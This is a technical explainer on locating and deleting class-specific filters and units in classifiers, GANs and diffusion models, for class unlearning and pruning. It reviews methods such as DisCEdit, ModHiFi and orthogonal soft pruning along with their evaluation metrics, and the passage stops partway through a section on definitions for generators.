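# Finding and removing class-specific components in GANs and diffusion models

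## Generators, classifiers and the two editing tasks

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "truck". An image generator takes random numbers, usually with a label or a written prompt, and returns a picture. Both consist of many small parts, and researchers can switch off one part at a time and see how the output changes. They have found parts of classifiers that matter a great deal for one class and little for the others. It is much less clear whether generators have such parts, or whether anyone can delete them without spoiling the rest of the generator's output.

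In *DISCEDIT* (NeurIPS 2024), Murti and Bhattacharyya ranked the filters of image classifiers by how well each one separates a class from the rest. They used the ranking both to make networks forget a class and to make networks smaller. In their conclusion, they note that the work covers only classifiers and name "unlearning and pruning of generative models" as a direction for further research.

### Filters and feature maps

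Most of the networks in that paper are convolutional. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, each a small block of weights that typically covers a 3-by-3 patch of the layer's input. The layer slides each filter across the input and, at each position, multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a grid called the filter's feature map, which has large values where the input resembles the filter's pattern. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps, which become the 64 channels of the next layer's input.

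A *unit* is one such channel, or one hidden neuron in a layer that has no grid. A *component* is any part of a network that an editor can change separately, from a whole layer down to a single entry of a weight matrix (a *weight connection*). Some papers on diffusion models call a weight connection a "neuron", a word that elsewhere means a unit. Deleting a filter means setting its weights to zero, so that its feature map is all zeros and later layers get nothing from it.

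### GANs

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, starting from a tiny grid and enlarging it layer by layer. The discriminator scores how likely a picture is to come from the training data. Training alternates between making the discriminator better at telling real pictures from generated ones and changing the generator so that its pictures score higher. Only the generator is useful after training. Some GANs also take a class label as input, such as "horse", so that a user can choose what the picture shows.

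For editing purposes, a convolutional GAN generator is much like a classifier run in reverse. It has filters and feature maps, and each position in a feature map corresponds roughly to a region of the output image. The generator produces the whole image in a single pass, and an editor who switches off a unit can immediately see which parts of the image change.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model needs many passes. During training, the engineer takes a picture, adds random noise in an amount that depends on a number $t$, the time step, and has the network predict the noise. In the notation of Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, a paper on unlearning, $\epsilon$ is the noise, $x_t$ the noisy picture, $c$ the class or prompt, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$. Training minimises the average squared error

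$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c)\rVert^2 .$$

Generation starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the sampling program removes some of it, and the cycle repeats until a picture is left. At each step most models run the network twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and combine the two predictions:

$$\hat\epsilon=(1-w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\varnothing)+w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid c).$$

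The number $w$ is the guidance weight. Fan and colleagues set it between 0 and 1. Users of Stable Diffusion, the best-known open model of this kind, usually set it well above 1, which exaggerates the prompt's effect. The same network parameters produce both predictions, so deleting a component can change what the model draws without a prompt as well as how it responds to one.

The number of steps varies widely. The small model in Fan and colleagues' demonstration takes 1,000. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), another unlearning paper, gives 50 to 100 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and only 1 to 4 for SDXL-Turbo, a later model built for speed. The early steps fix the coarse layout of the scene and the later ones fill in detail. This makes a component harder to score, because it acts at every step, on inputs that range from static to a nearly finished picture, and may matter at some steps but not others.

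Stable Diffusion also saves computation by running the whole process on a compressed version of the picture, which a separate decoder then expands into pixels.

A separate network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. The image network receives these vectors through *cross-attention* layers. Each position in the image grid produces a query vector, and each word vector produces a key and a value. The layer compares the query with every key and adds to that position a weighted average of the values, with the largest weights on the words whose keys match best. In matrix form the result is $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})\,V$, where $Q$ comes from the image, $K$ and $V$ come from the text, and $d$ is the length of a key. A layer usually runs several of these operations in parallel, called *attention heads*, each with its own learned weights. After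 attention comes a *feed-forward* layer, which processes each position separately. One matrix expands the vector into a larger set of hidden neurons, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron, and a second matrix reduces the result to the original size.

### U-Nets and diffusion transformers

The U-Net, one of two main designs for the network that predicts the noise, is largely convolutional. Its first half shrinks the grid in stages while adding channels, and its second half enlarges the grid. Skip connections carry feature maps directly from each shrinking stage to the matching enlarging stage. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 use a U-Net with attention and feed-forward layers at several stages.

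A diffusion transformer cuts the compressed picture into small patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes all the vectors through a long stack of near-identical blocks. Each block has an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, and none of them shrinks or enlarges the picture. Some of these models keep cross-attention for the text. Others, such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, put the word vectors and the patch vectors into one sequence and apply attention to the whole sequence.

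The components that can be removed depend on the model's architecture. A U-Net has convolutional filters similar to those Murti and Bhattacharyya ranked. In a transformer, the candidates are attention heads, hidden neurons, weight connections and entire blocks. If the transformer processes text and image in a shared sequence, it has no separate text layer to target.

### Forgetting a class and shrinking a network

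Unlearning means removing the influence of some of the training data from a finished model. Fan and colleagues call the data to be forgotten the *forget set* and the rest the *retain set*. Ideally, the edited model would match one trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Retraining a large generator takes far too much compute, so most methods alter the existing weights. In class unlearning, the forget set holds every example of one class. Text-to-image models usually have no list of classes, so the target is a *concept*, meaning anything a prompt can name, such as an object, a painter's style or a person. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) uses the example of "horse". The edited model should stop producing horses when prompted for them and keep its quality on unrelated prompts.

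Pruning has a different purpose. It removes parts of a network to save memory and computation, and the aim is that no class suffers.

Deleting components can serve both class unlearning and pruning. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024), Shah, Ilyas and Madry define editing by deletion as a search for a set of components whose removal substantially changes the model's output on target examples but not on reference examples. For class unlearning, the target examples are the forget set and the reference examples are the retain set. Pruning has no target examples, and its reference examples cover every class.

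Suppose, then, that an engineer has a score between 0 and 1 for how much each class depends on each component. The numbers here are invented:

| Component | Airplane | Horse | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

To forget airplanes, the engineer deletes A, which only airplanes depend on. To shrink the network, the engineer deletes C, which no class depends on. B is shared between classes, so it should stay in both cases. Deleting D would help erase airplanes but would damage trucks. If deleting A alone does not erase airplanes, the engineer has to choose between incomplete forgetting and worse trucks.

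Early evidence is mixed on how often real networks contain rows like A. Murti and Bhattacharyya could remove single classes from ten-class classifiers, but they report that they generally could not find class-specific components when there were many classes. A text-to-image model covers far more concepts than any classifier they tested, so rows like D may be typical there.

There is also evidence that forgetting methods designed for classifiers do badly in generators. Fan and colleagues applied four of them to a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, to try to make it forget airplanes. Two of the methods, gradient ascent (training in reverse on the forget set) and random labelling (training on the forget set with wrong labels), ruined the other classes. The other two, further training on the retain set and a variant that also pushes many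 weights towards zero, left the airplanes in place. A model trained from scratch without airplanes drew something unrelated when asked for one, and its other classes stayed intact. The published comparison is a panel of sample images, and none of the four methods involves finding and deleting class-specific components, so it remains open whether that approach would work better.

### Structured and unstructured pruning

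In either task, the engineer's choice of components is a *mask*, a list of zeros and ones that marks which components to delete and which to keep. What the mask covers matters a lot in practice.

Unstructured pruning sets scattered individual weights to zero. If it zeroes a tenth of the entries in a layer's 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix, the matrix keeps its shape, and ordinary hardware still performs a million multiplications per input vector, including a hundred thousand by zero. Structured pruning removes whole filters, neurons, attention heads or layers. Removing 100 of the same layer's 1,000 outputs shrinks its matrix to 900 by 1,000 and removes 100 inputs from the next layer, which saves both time and memory.

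Setting individual weights to zero is enough to make a generator forget a class. It is also more precise than removing whole units, because a unit that serves several classes may have individual connections that serve mainly one. A faster generator requires structured pruning, or special software and hardware that can skip the zeros, so a paper that reports "10% of weights removed" has not yet shown a speedup.

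### Measures

To measure *forgetting accuracy*, the tester has the edited generator produce pictures of the erased class and counts how often an outside classifier still recognises the class. Lower is better. *Preserving accuracy* is the same measure for the classes that should stay, so higher is better. Names and directions vary between papers. For their classifier experiments, Fan and colleagues report "unlearning accuracy", which is one minus the accuracy on the forget set, so a high number means success.

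Neither figure means much alone. A generator that nobody has edited has excellent preserving accuracy, and a generator that produces only static has perfect forgetting accuracy. *Forget-It-All* (2026), which tests on Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes, combines the two in a harmonic mean. With forgetting accuracy $F$ and preserving accuracy $P$, the score is

$$\frac{2P(1-F)}{P+(1-F)} .$$

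An unedited model with $P=F=0.95$ scores about 0.10. A model with $P=0.80$ and $F=0.10$ scores about 0.85, even though it has lost some quality on the classes it should keep.

A classifier may recognise a horse in a picture that any person would call ugly or broken, so most papers add a measure of image quality. The usual one is the *Fréchet Inception Distance*, or FID. The tester passes two sets of pictures, for instance real photographs and generated ones, through a standard classifier called Inception, and records the activations of one of its last layers. With means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1,\Sigma_2$ of those activations,

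$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower FID means that the two sets are more alike. Because FID describes whole sets, an FID computed over a hundred classes may hardly change even if an edit ruins one of them.

The *CLIP score* measures how well a picture matches its prompt. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures, maps pictures and texts into the same vector space. The score is the cosine of the angle between the picture's vector and the prompt's, often multiplied by 100. After a successful edit, the score should fall for prompts that name the erased concept and stay about the same for others.

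### The generators in use and the generators in the studies

The image generators most people use in late 2026 are commercial services. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Google's image models are called Nano Banana, and Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page says they are built on Gemini, its general-purpose model. In November, Google began moving its Google Pics editor to Nano Banana 2.1 (Gangwar, *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*, 2026). At the end of that month, ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 entered in eleventh place on the image ranking of Arena, a site where users vote between unnamed models. That was the highest place of any Chinese model (IT之家, *AI大模型周榜*, 2026). The newest of these generators is FLUX 3.1 Image, released on December 3. Black Forest Labs offers companies a licence to the FLUX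 weights (*Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image*, 2026).

Deleting components requires a model's weights, so outside researchers depend on models whose makers publish them. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) introduced one with 5.6 billion parameters in October and compared it with two other open models, Qwen-Image 2.1 (7 billion) and Krea 2 (12.9 billion). These counts exclude the text encoders. In NVIDIA's speed tests, the base version of Klein takes 50 steps per picture, and a version that Black Forest Labs trained to need fewer steps takes 16.

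Most of the evidence on class-specific components comes from older and smaller models. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 date from 2022, and their U-Net has about 0.86 billion parameters, less than a sixth as many as Klein. The diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 are far smaller. Their images are tiny and their ten classes overlap little, which probably makes a class easier to isolate than in a model that generates images from open-ended text prompts. A university group can also afford to retrain a CIFAR-10 model from scratch without the erased class and compare the edited model with the retrained one, which it could not do with any current commercial model.

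## How class-discriminative filters are found in classifiers

To find the filters that a classifier uses to recognise airplanes, an engineer runs two sets of pictures through it, one of airplanes and one of everything else, and records the feature maps each filter produces. The filters whose feature maps differ clearly between the two sets are the *discriminative* filters for airplanes. The methods below differ mainly in how they measure this difference.

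### Total variation distance

Take one filter. Let $P$ be the distribution of its feature map over airplane pictures and $Q$ its distribution over all other pictures, with densities $p$ and $q$. The *total variation distance* (TV) is the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac12\int|p(x)-q(x)|\,dx .$$

It is 0 if the filter behaves identically on both sets and 1 if the two sets never produce the same feature map.

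Murti and Bhattacharyya use TV because it fixes the error rate of the best airplane detector that anyone could build on that filter alone. Suppose the detector receives one feature map, drawn from $P$ or $Q$ with equal chance, and has to guess which. Its best strategy is to pick whichever density is higher at that point, so it errs with probability $\tfrac12\int\min(p,q)$. Because $\min(p,q)=\tfrac12(p+q-|p-q|)$, the integral equals $1-\mathrm{TV}$. The lowest achievable error, called the Bayes error rate $R^*$, therefore satisfies

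$$2R^*(P,Q)=1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

A TV of 0.68 means that the best detector is wrong 16% of the time. At a TV of 0, it is wrong 50% of the time.

### A lower bound from simple averages

A feature map can contain hundreds of numbers, and a few hundred pictures are far too few to estimate a density over that many dimensions. Murti and Bhattacharyya instead compute a lower bound on TV that needs only averages. They choose a test function $f$ (in their terms a "witness function") that turns a feature map into a single number. Write $\bar f_P$ for the average of $f$ over $P$ and $\overline{f^2}_P$ for the average of its square, and likewise for $Q$. Then

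$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\;\ge\;\frac{(\bar f_P-\bar f_Q)^2}{2\,\big(\overline{f^2}_P+\overline{f^2}_Q\big)} .$$

The proof takes one line:

$$(\bar f_P-\bar f_Q)^2=\Big(\int (p-q)f\Big)^2\le\int|p-q|\,\int|p-q|f^2\le 2\,\mathrm{TV}\,\big(\overline{f^2}_P+\overline{f^2}_Q\big).$$

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, applied to $\sqrt{|p-q|}$ and $\sqrt{|p-q|}\,|f|$. The second holds because $\int|p-q|=2\,\mathrm{TV}$ and $|p-q|$ is never larger than $p+q$.

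Suppose that a filter outputs a single number, distributed as $N(0,1)$ for airplanes and $N(2,1)$ for other pictures (the mean comes first, then the variance). With $f(x)=x-1$ the two averages are $-1$ and $1$, so the numerator is 4. Each mean square is $1+1=2$, so the denominator is $2\times4=8$ and the bound is 0.5. The true TV is about 0.68. Some other cases:

| Airplanes | Other pictures | Test function | Bound | True TV |
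|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N(0,1)$ | $N(2,1)$ | $x-1$ | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| $N(0,1)$ | $N(2,1)$ | $x$ | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| $N(0,1)$ | $N(0.2,1)$ | $x-0.1$ | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| $N(0,1)$ | $N(0,9)$ | $x$ | 0 | 0.48 |
| $N(0,1)$ | $N(0,9)$ | $e^{-x^2}$ | 0.10 | 0.48 |

The choice of test function matters. In the last two rows, the filter's output has the same average for both sets but a much wider spread for one, so a test function that compares only the averages can't detect the difference.

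The bound is also much too low for weak filters. When the means of two such bell curves differ by $\delta$, the bound equals $\delta^2/(4+\delta^2)$. For small $\delta$, this shrinks with the square of the gap, while the true TV shrinks only in proportion to the gap. This matters because weak filters can add up. Together, a hundred independent filters, each with a gap of 0.2, separate the two sets exactly as well as one filter with a gap of 2. But that one filter scores 0.5, while each of the hundred scores about 0.01. A network that represents "airplane" weakly across many filters would therefore appear to have no airplane filters.

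### From the score to an edit

DisCEdit-U, Murti and Bhattacharyya's unlearning method, scores every filter for the class to be forgotten, ranks the filters within each layer, and deletes the top few, with the number for each layer chosen beforehand. In the experiments, the test function is $f(x)=\exp(-\lVert x\rVert^2)$, which equals 1 for an all-zero feature map and falls towards 0 as the map's values grow in magnitude. A filter scores high if its feature map stays near zero for one set of images but not for the other. The method requires four averages per filter and no gradients or training loss.

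TV and the bound are both symmetric, so a filter that responds to everything except airplanes can get the same score as one that responds only to airplanes. Deleting the first filter would hurt the other nine classes but not airplanes. The score also does not account for what later layers do with the filter's output. It measures how well one could predict the class from that output, not how much the network relies on the filter.

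DisCEdit-SP, the version for structured pruning, scores each filter by its *lowest* score over all classes, then keeps the top filters and deletes the rest. Murti and Bhattacharyya describe the aim as deleting filters that discriminate no class, but with this formula a filter that discriminates only one class can be deleted too. The filters that survive longest are those that help separate every class from the others. If the numbers in the table of components A to D above were TV scores, component A, which matters only for airplanes, would score 0.1, hardly better than the useless component C.

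Murti and Bhattacharyya tested DisCEdit-SP on VGG networks, which are plain stacks of convolutional layers, and on ResNets, which add shortcuts that carry each block's input past the block. (The number in a network's name is its number of layers.) A VGG19 lost 0.12 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 after they removed 72.4% of its parameters and fine-tuned it (trained it further) for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. A ResNet50 lost 2.58 points on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, after they removed 40.8% of its parameters and fine-tuned it for 100 epochs. Without fine-tuning, removing only 11% lowered its accuracy by 18 points. In another test, removing 84.7% of a VGG16's parameters lowered its accuracy by 83 points, leaving it close to guessing. Fine-tuning then brought it back to within 0.15 points of its original accuracy. Two rival scores did almost as well in that test, with losses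 of 0.20 and 0.21 points, so when this much is removed, the retraining probably matters more than the choice of filters.

### Unlearning with ten classes and with a hundred

For the unlearning experiments, Murti and Bhattacharyya scored filters on 256 pictures of the class to be forgotten and 1,024 pictures of the others. They took these from the training sets, although the method would also work with other pictures of the same kind. They considered only the last eight layers of VGG16 and the last block of ResNet56. The ViT in the table is a small vision transformer that they trained themselves, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. The results are averages over the choice of class, in per cent:

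| Data | Network | Accuracy before | Forgotten class, deletion only | Other classes, deletion only | Forgotten class, larger deletion and 1 epoch | Other classes, larger deletion and 1 epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 94.2 | 8.7 | 82.5 | 3.7 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet56 | 94.4 | 16.3 | 85.9 | 9.7 | 89.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | 92.2 | 9.4 | 83.9 | 6.0 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 88.2 | 16.5 | 66.3 | 11.0 | 71.2 |
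| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | 74.0 | 11.3 | 68.0 | 10.7 | 72.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet56 | 72.6 | 31.1 | 60.4 | 17.9 | 68.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT | 69.5 | 13.1 | 44.2 | 14.6 | 61.0 |

The original table's caption is wrong. In it, Murti and Bhattacharyya define "FA", the column for the forgotten class, as the drop in accuracy, but it must be the accuracy that is left. A drop of 8.7 points would mean that the method had failed, but in the abstract they report reducing accuracy on the class by over 80%.

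On CIFAR-10, some filters seem to matter much more for one class than for the rest. Deleting 5.4% of VGG16's weights lowered accuracy by 85 points on the forgotten class and by 12 points on the others, which is still a considerable loss. In their introduction, Murti and Bhattacharyya mention a drop of 83 points on the forgotten class and a gain of 1.2 on the rest without fine-tuning, but no average in the table is close to that. For comparison, gradient ascent on VGG16 left accuracy at 22.5% on the forgotten class and 88.8% on the others.

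Forgetting works least well in ResNet56 on CIFAR-100, where accuracy on the forgotten class is still 31%. Murti and Bhattacharyya observe that the method works much less well once the classes outnumber the filters in a layer, and leave the reason to future work. The likely reason is that the last block of this ResNet has only 64 filters per layer, too few for each of the hundred classes to have its own, so the network has to represent classes as combinations of shared filters. The method works much better on VGG16, which has 512 filters in each of its later layers, with the same hundred classes. But width can't be the only factor, because the ViT loses more than 20 points of accuracy on its other classes even when there are only ten classes.

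Classes also share discriminative filters in the ten-class networks. Plots of individual filters show that class 0 (airplanes) and class 8 (ships) have some in common in both ResNet56 and VGG16. Perhaps those filters respond to a smooth blue background. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (Kim and Do, 2025) avoids this problem by treating a class as a direction in the last layer's representation instead of a set of filters.

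### Why fine-tuning can bring the class back

Murti and Bhattacharyya also found that fine-tuning on the remaining classes raises accuracy on the forgotten class, unless they delete many more filters first. So before the extra epoch of fine-tuning reported in the last two columns of the table, they deleted 18.4% of VGG16's weights, compared with 5.4% for the middle two columns, and 22% of ResNet56's, compared with 1.8%. They don't explain this effect either.

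One plausible account is that deletion removes the strongest airplane filters but leaves many weak ones, along with the output weights that use them to predict "airplane". It also disrupts the inputs to every later layer. Fine-tuning repairs those layers for the classes in the training data, which also helps the network recognise airplanes because they share features with ships and birds. However, every training step on a ship also penalises the network for giving any probability to "airplane", and with enough steps this penalty should outweigh the benefit from shared features.

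*Federated Unlearning via Class-Discriminative Pruning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2021), the earliest work in this line, also fits this account. Accuracy on the removed class stays at 0% through a long fine-tuning. The paper studies federated learning, where many devices train a shared model but keep their pictures to themselves, so the central server cannot see them. Each device sends the server only a table of each channel's average activation for each class.

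The server scores the channels with TF-IDF, a formula from document search that ranks a word highly for a document if the word is frequent in that document and rare in others. Here, channels replace words and classes replace documents. The first factor is the channel's share of its layer's total activation for the target class. The second is $\log\frac{1+C}{1+n}$, where $C$ is the number of classes and $n$ is the number of classes for which the channel is at least as active as the layer's average channel. With ten classes, the second factor is about 1.7 for a channel that only one class activates strongly and 0 for a channel that all ten activate strongly. Unlike TV, TF-IDF cannot give a channel a high score for airplanes if the channel is silent for airplanes.

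When Wang and colleagues pruned 5% of the channels in a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 91.5% to 0%, but accuracy on the other nine classes also fell, from 83.3% to 20.8%. For ResNet56 and VGG19, accuracy on the other nine fell to 11.11%, which a network would get by giving the same answer for every picture. Fine-tuning then restored ResNet20's accuracy on the other classes to 86.4%, against 86.3% for a network retrained from scratch, in roughly a ninth of the retraining time. The method saves retraining time, but it is weak evidence for class-specific channels, because pruning badly damaged the whole network, which then relearned the nine classes it was still shown. Wang and colleagues also did not give an unpruned network the same fine-tuning, which would have shown how much the pruning contributed.

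The use of TV began with pruning. *TVSPrune* (Murti, Narshana and Bhattacharyya, 2023) proposed the *discriminative filters hypothesis*, that well-trained networks contain discriminative filters and one can prune the others with little harm. In some cases, the method removed up to 60% of a network's parameters with a 2% loss of accuracy, without fine-tuning. To compute distances, it assumed that a filter's outputs are normally distributed within each class. Murti and Bhattacharyya later tested this assumption on VGG16 with a standard normality test and found that it fails badly in the layers near the output, so they wanted a bound that works for any distribution.

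### ModHiFi and subset fidelity

Kashyap, Murti and colleagues (2025), in *ModHiFi*, drop TV and ask how well a few components can reproduce a layer's output on their own. Their component is smaller than a filter. Channel $c$ of a convolutional layer's output is a sum over the input channels, $Y_c=\sum_i A_{ci}$, where $A_{ci}$ is what input channel $i$ contributes. The same notation covers the feed-forward layers of a transformer, with hidden neurons in place of input channels. (Kashyap and colleagues leave attention layers for later.) The *subset fidelity* of a set $S$ of contributions is

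$$\mathrm{FS}_c(S)=\max_{\delta}\left(1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Y_c-\sum_{i\in S}\delta_i A_{ci}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Y_c\rVert^2}\right).$$

The factors $\delta_i$ rescale the remaining contributions to compensate for the missing ones. Fidelity is 1 if the set can reproduce the output perfectly and 0 if it is no better than an empty set, and adding a component never lowers it. It is much like the share of variance that a regression explains.

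Finding the best set of a given size is NP-hard. For a single component, however, there is a closed form. The best factor is $\alpha=\mathbb{E}\langle Y_c,A_{ci}\rangle/\mathbb{E}\lVert A_{ci}\rVert^2$, and substituting it gives

$$\mathrm{FS}_c(\{i\})=\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}\langle Y_c,A_{ci}\rangle\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert Y_c\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert A_{ci}\rVert^2},$$

a squared correlation between the contribution and the whole output. Kashyap and colleagues compute this for every component and take the highest-scoring ones. They prove that this yields the best set if the contributions are uncorrelated.

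Real contributions are usually correlated, so the shortcut can fail. Suppose two contributions both equal $Z$ and a third equals $W$, where $Z$ and $W$ are independent, with mean 0 and variances 1 and 2. The output is $2Z+W$. Each copy of $Z$ has a fidelity of 0.67 and $W$ has 0.33, so the shortcut keeps the two copies of $Z$, whose joint fidelity is still only 0.67. One copy of $Z$ together with $W$ would reproduce the output perfectly.

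The score is computed from a single layer, so Kashyap and colleagues also prove that the error at the network's final output is at most a constant times the error in that layer. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the constant in the proof can reach 38 orders of magnitude, which makes the guarantee too loose to be useful. The ratios of output error to layer error that they measured were between about 10 and 50. They give more persuasive evidence by removing about 22% of the components from a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by roughly 70 points when they removed high-fidelity components, 32 points when they chose at random, and 1 point when they removed low-fidelity ones.

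For pruning, ModHiFi keeps the high-fidelity components and rescales them. One pruned ResNet-50 reached 73.8% accuracy on ImageNet, down from 76.1%, and ran 2.4 times as fast on a GPU, but only after a long final round of training. For unlearning, Kashyap and colleagues compute fidelity on images of the class to be forgotten and set the highest-scoring components to zero. Because the scoring step uses no images of other classes, it cannot distinguish components that matter only for the target class from those that matter for every class.

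They also do without the original training data. For CIFAR-10 they used pictures from CIFAR5M, a public set of synthetic images that a diffusion model generated and another network labelled. The results, in per cent:

| Network | Method | Forgotten class | Other classes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 95.0 | 95.0 | |
| ResNet-50 | gradient ascent | 6.6 | 93.4 | 30 |
| ResNet-50 | ModHiFi | 0.2 | 93.0 | 10 |
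| Swin-T | none | 92.3 | 92.3 | |
| Swin-T | ModHiFi | 8.8 | 73.6 | 2 |

The method works very well on ResNet-50, removing the class almost completely without fine-tuning and lowering accuracy on the other classes by two points. It does much worse on Swin-T, a vision transformer. A transformer layer adds its output to its input, so zeroing the selected weights would let the class information in the input pass straight through. Kashyap and colleagues therefore reverse the sign of those weights instead. Three epochs of fine-tuning on synthetic pictures of the other classes raised accuracy on those classes to 83.6%. As before, the thoroughly deleted class did not recover, with accuracy of 0.1% after fine-tuning.

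Kashyap and colleagues ran their own implementation of DisCEdit-U on the same networks. On ResNet-50, it left 3.2% accuracy on the forgotten class and 91.6% on the others, both worse than ModHiFi's results. On VGG19, ModHiFi left slightly lower accuracy on the forgotten class (0.9% against 2.4% for DisCEdit-U), but it also kept less on the other classes (77.9% against 84.2%). DisCEdit-U scores higher on VGG19 by the harmonic mean of forgetting and preserving defined earlier, at 0.90 to 0.87. A score that ignores the other classes might be expected to reduce their accuracy in this way when the classes share many of the network's components.

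### Weakening filters instead of deleting them

*Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning* (Gong, Yang and Tang, 2025) uses a much simpler score. A filter's score is the highest value in its feature map, averaged over pictures of the target class, minus the same average over the other classes. A large positive score marks a filter for the target class. Like TF-IDF, this score is directional, and it can be computed from a handful of pictures.

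Their more interesting idea is to prepare the network for forgetting during its original training. They add a penalty, $\lVert WW^\top-I\rVert_F$, where each row of $W$ holds the weights of one filter. The penalty is zero when the rows have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular, so it discourages filters from overlapping. On CIFAR-10, they pruned the top 5% of filters from a ResNet-18 trained this way and from an ordinary one. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to 0% in the first network but only to 43.3% in the second, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at about 90% in both. How cleanly a class can be removed therefore depends partly on how the network was trained, and an ordinary network may have fewer class-specific filters than it could have with almost the same accuracy.

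Gong and colleagues prune softly, by ranking the $N$ selected filters and multiplying the weights of the $k$-th by $1-S_k$, with $S_k=\max(\lambda,\,1-k/N)$. For five filters and $\lambda=0.4$, the factors are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. With $\lambda=0.4$, the ResNet-18 forgot the airplane class completely and kept 90.3% accuracy on the others. With $\lambda=1$, which deletes the same filters, it kept only 66.5%. Other classes therefore rely heavily on the top airplane filters, even in a network trained to keep its filters apart. Reducing those filters' weights is enough to make the network forget airplanes.

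The edit takes a fraction of a second, while pruning and fine-tuning with Wang and colleagues' method took 873 seconds on the same task. The edit's time excludes the special training it requires, which is also the main obstacle to using it, because someone who downloads a finished network cannot add the penalty to its training.

### What the procedure takes for granted

All these methods start from a fixed list of labels, so "everything else" has a clear meaning. For a CIFAR-10 network, it means the nine other classes, and the engineer can sample pictures from each. A filter's score depends on that sample. For example, a filter that responds to wings separates airplanes from trucks much better than from birds, so its score would change if the comparison set contained more birds.

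They also rely on each picture passing through the network once, so each filter has one feature map per picture and one distribution per class, which is all the definition of TV requires. The input already contains the class, and the filter only has to respond to it.

These unlearning experiments mostly judge success by accuracy, which should be near zero on the forgotten class and unchanged on the rest. Blocking the label "airplane" at the output would pass that test perfectly while leaving every airplane filter in place. Wang et al. and Gong et al. therefore added a membership inference attack, which uses the network's outputs to guess whether a particular picture was in the training data. The attack's success rate against Wang et al.'s edited networks was within 0.63 points of its rate against retrained ones. The experiments didn't need to measure output quality, because a classifier outputs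 only a label.

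## What should count as class-specific in a generator

A classifier predicts a class from an image, while a conditional generator produces an image from a class label, so the same measurement can mean different things in the two networks. A classifier filter that behaves differently for airplanes is responding to something in the pixels that distinguishes them, but a generator unit that does the same may only be carrying the label the user supplied.

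### Why every layer separates the classes

Let $r$ be all the activations at some layer of a generator and $f$ the layers after it, so that the picture is $x=f(r)$. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) points out that $r$ contains everything $f$ needs to make the picture, so it must also contain the information about which objects the picture shows. The paper investigates how the layer encodes that information.

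Total variation distance makes the argument precise. Processing can never increase it, so

$$\mathrm{TV}(r_{\text{dog}},r_{\text{other}})\;\ge\;\mathrm{TV}(x_{\text{dog}},x_{\text{other}}).$$

If the best possible observer confuses the generator's dogs with its other pictures 1% of the time, the total variation distance (TV) between the two sets of pictures is 0.98. At every layer that the whole picture passes through, the TV between the activations for dogs and for other pictures is at least 0.98, however the network works internally. In a classifier, the TV between the input pictures is an upper bound instead, because no layer can separate the classes better than the input pictures do.

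The inequality applies to a whole layer, so a single unit could still separate the classes very little. But the label can easily make single units separate them too. For example, suppose a first layer has random, untrained weights and receives only a vector $e_c$ for class $c$. A unit with weights $w$ outputs $w\cdot e_c$, which is almost certainly a different number for each class. Its TV is therefore 1 for every class, even though the network can't generate images yet.

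*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in a generator of kitchen images that is active where lamp shades appear. The unit can't be detecting lamp shades, because it activates before the picture exists.

Diffusion models complicate this because, after the first few steps, their input includes a partly formed image. A unit may then respond to the dog in that image, as a classifier's filter would, to the word "dog", or to both, and its activations alone do not show which.

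### Five candidate definitions

The most direct transfer from classifiers is the distance that Murti and Bhattacharyya use, now between unit $i$'s activations while the generator draws class $c$ and while it draws the other classes, written $\bar c$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_{i,c},\,P_{i,\bar c}).$$

This definition has the weakness just described.

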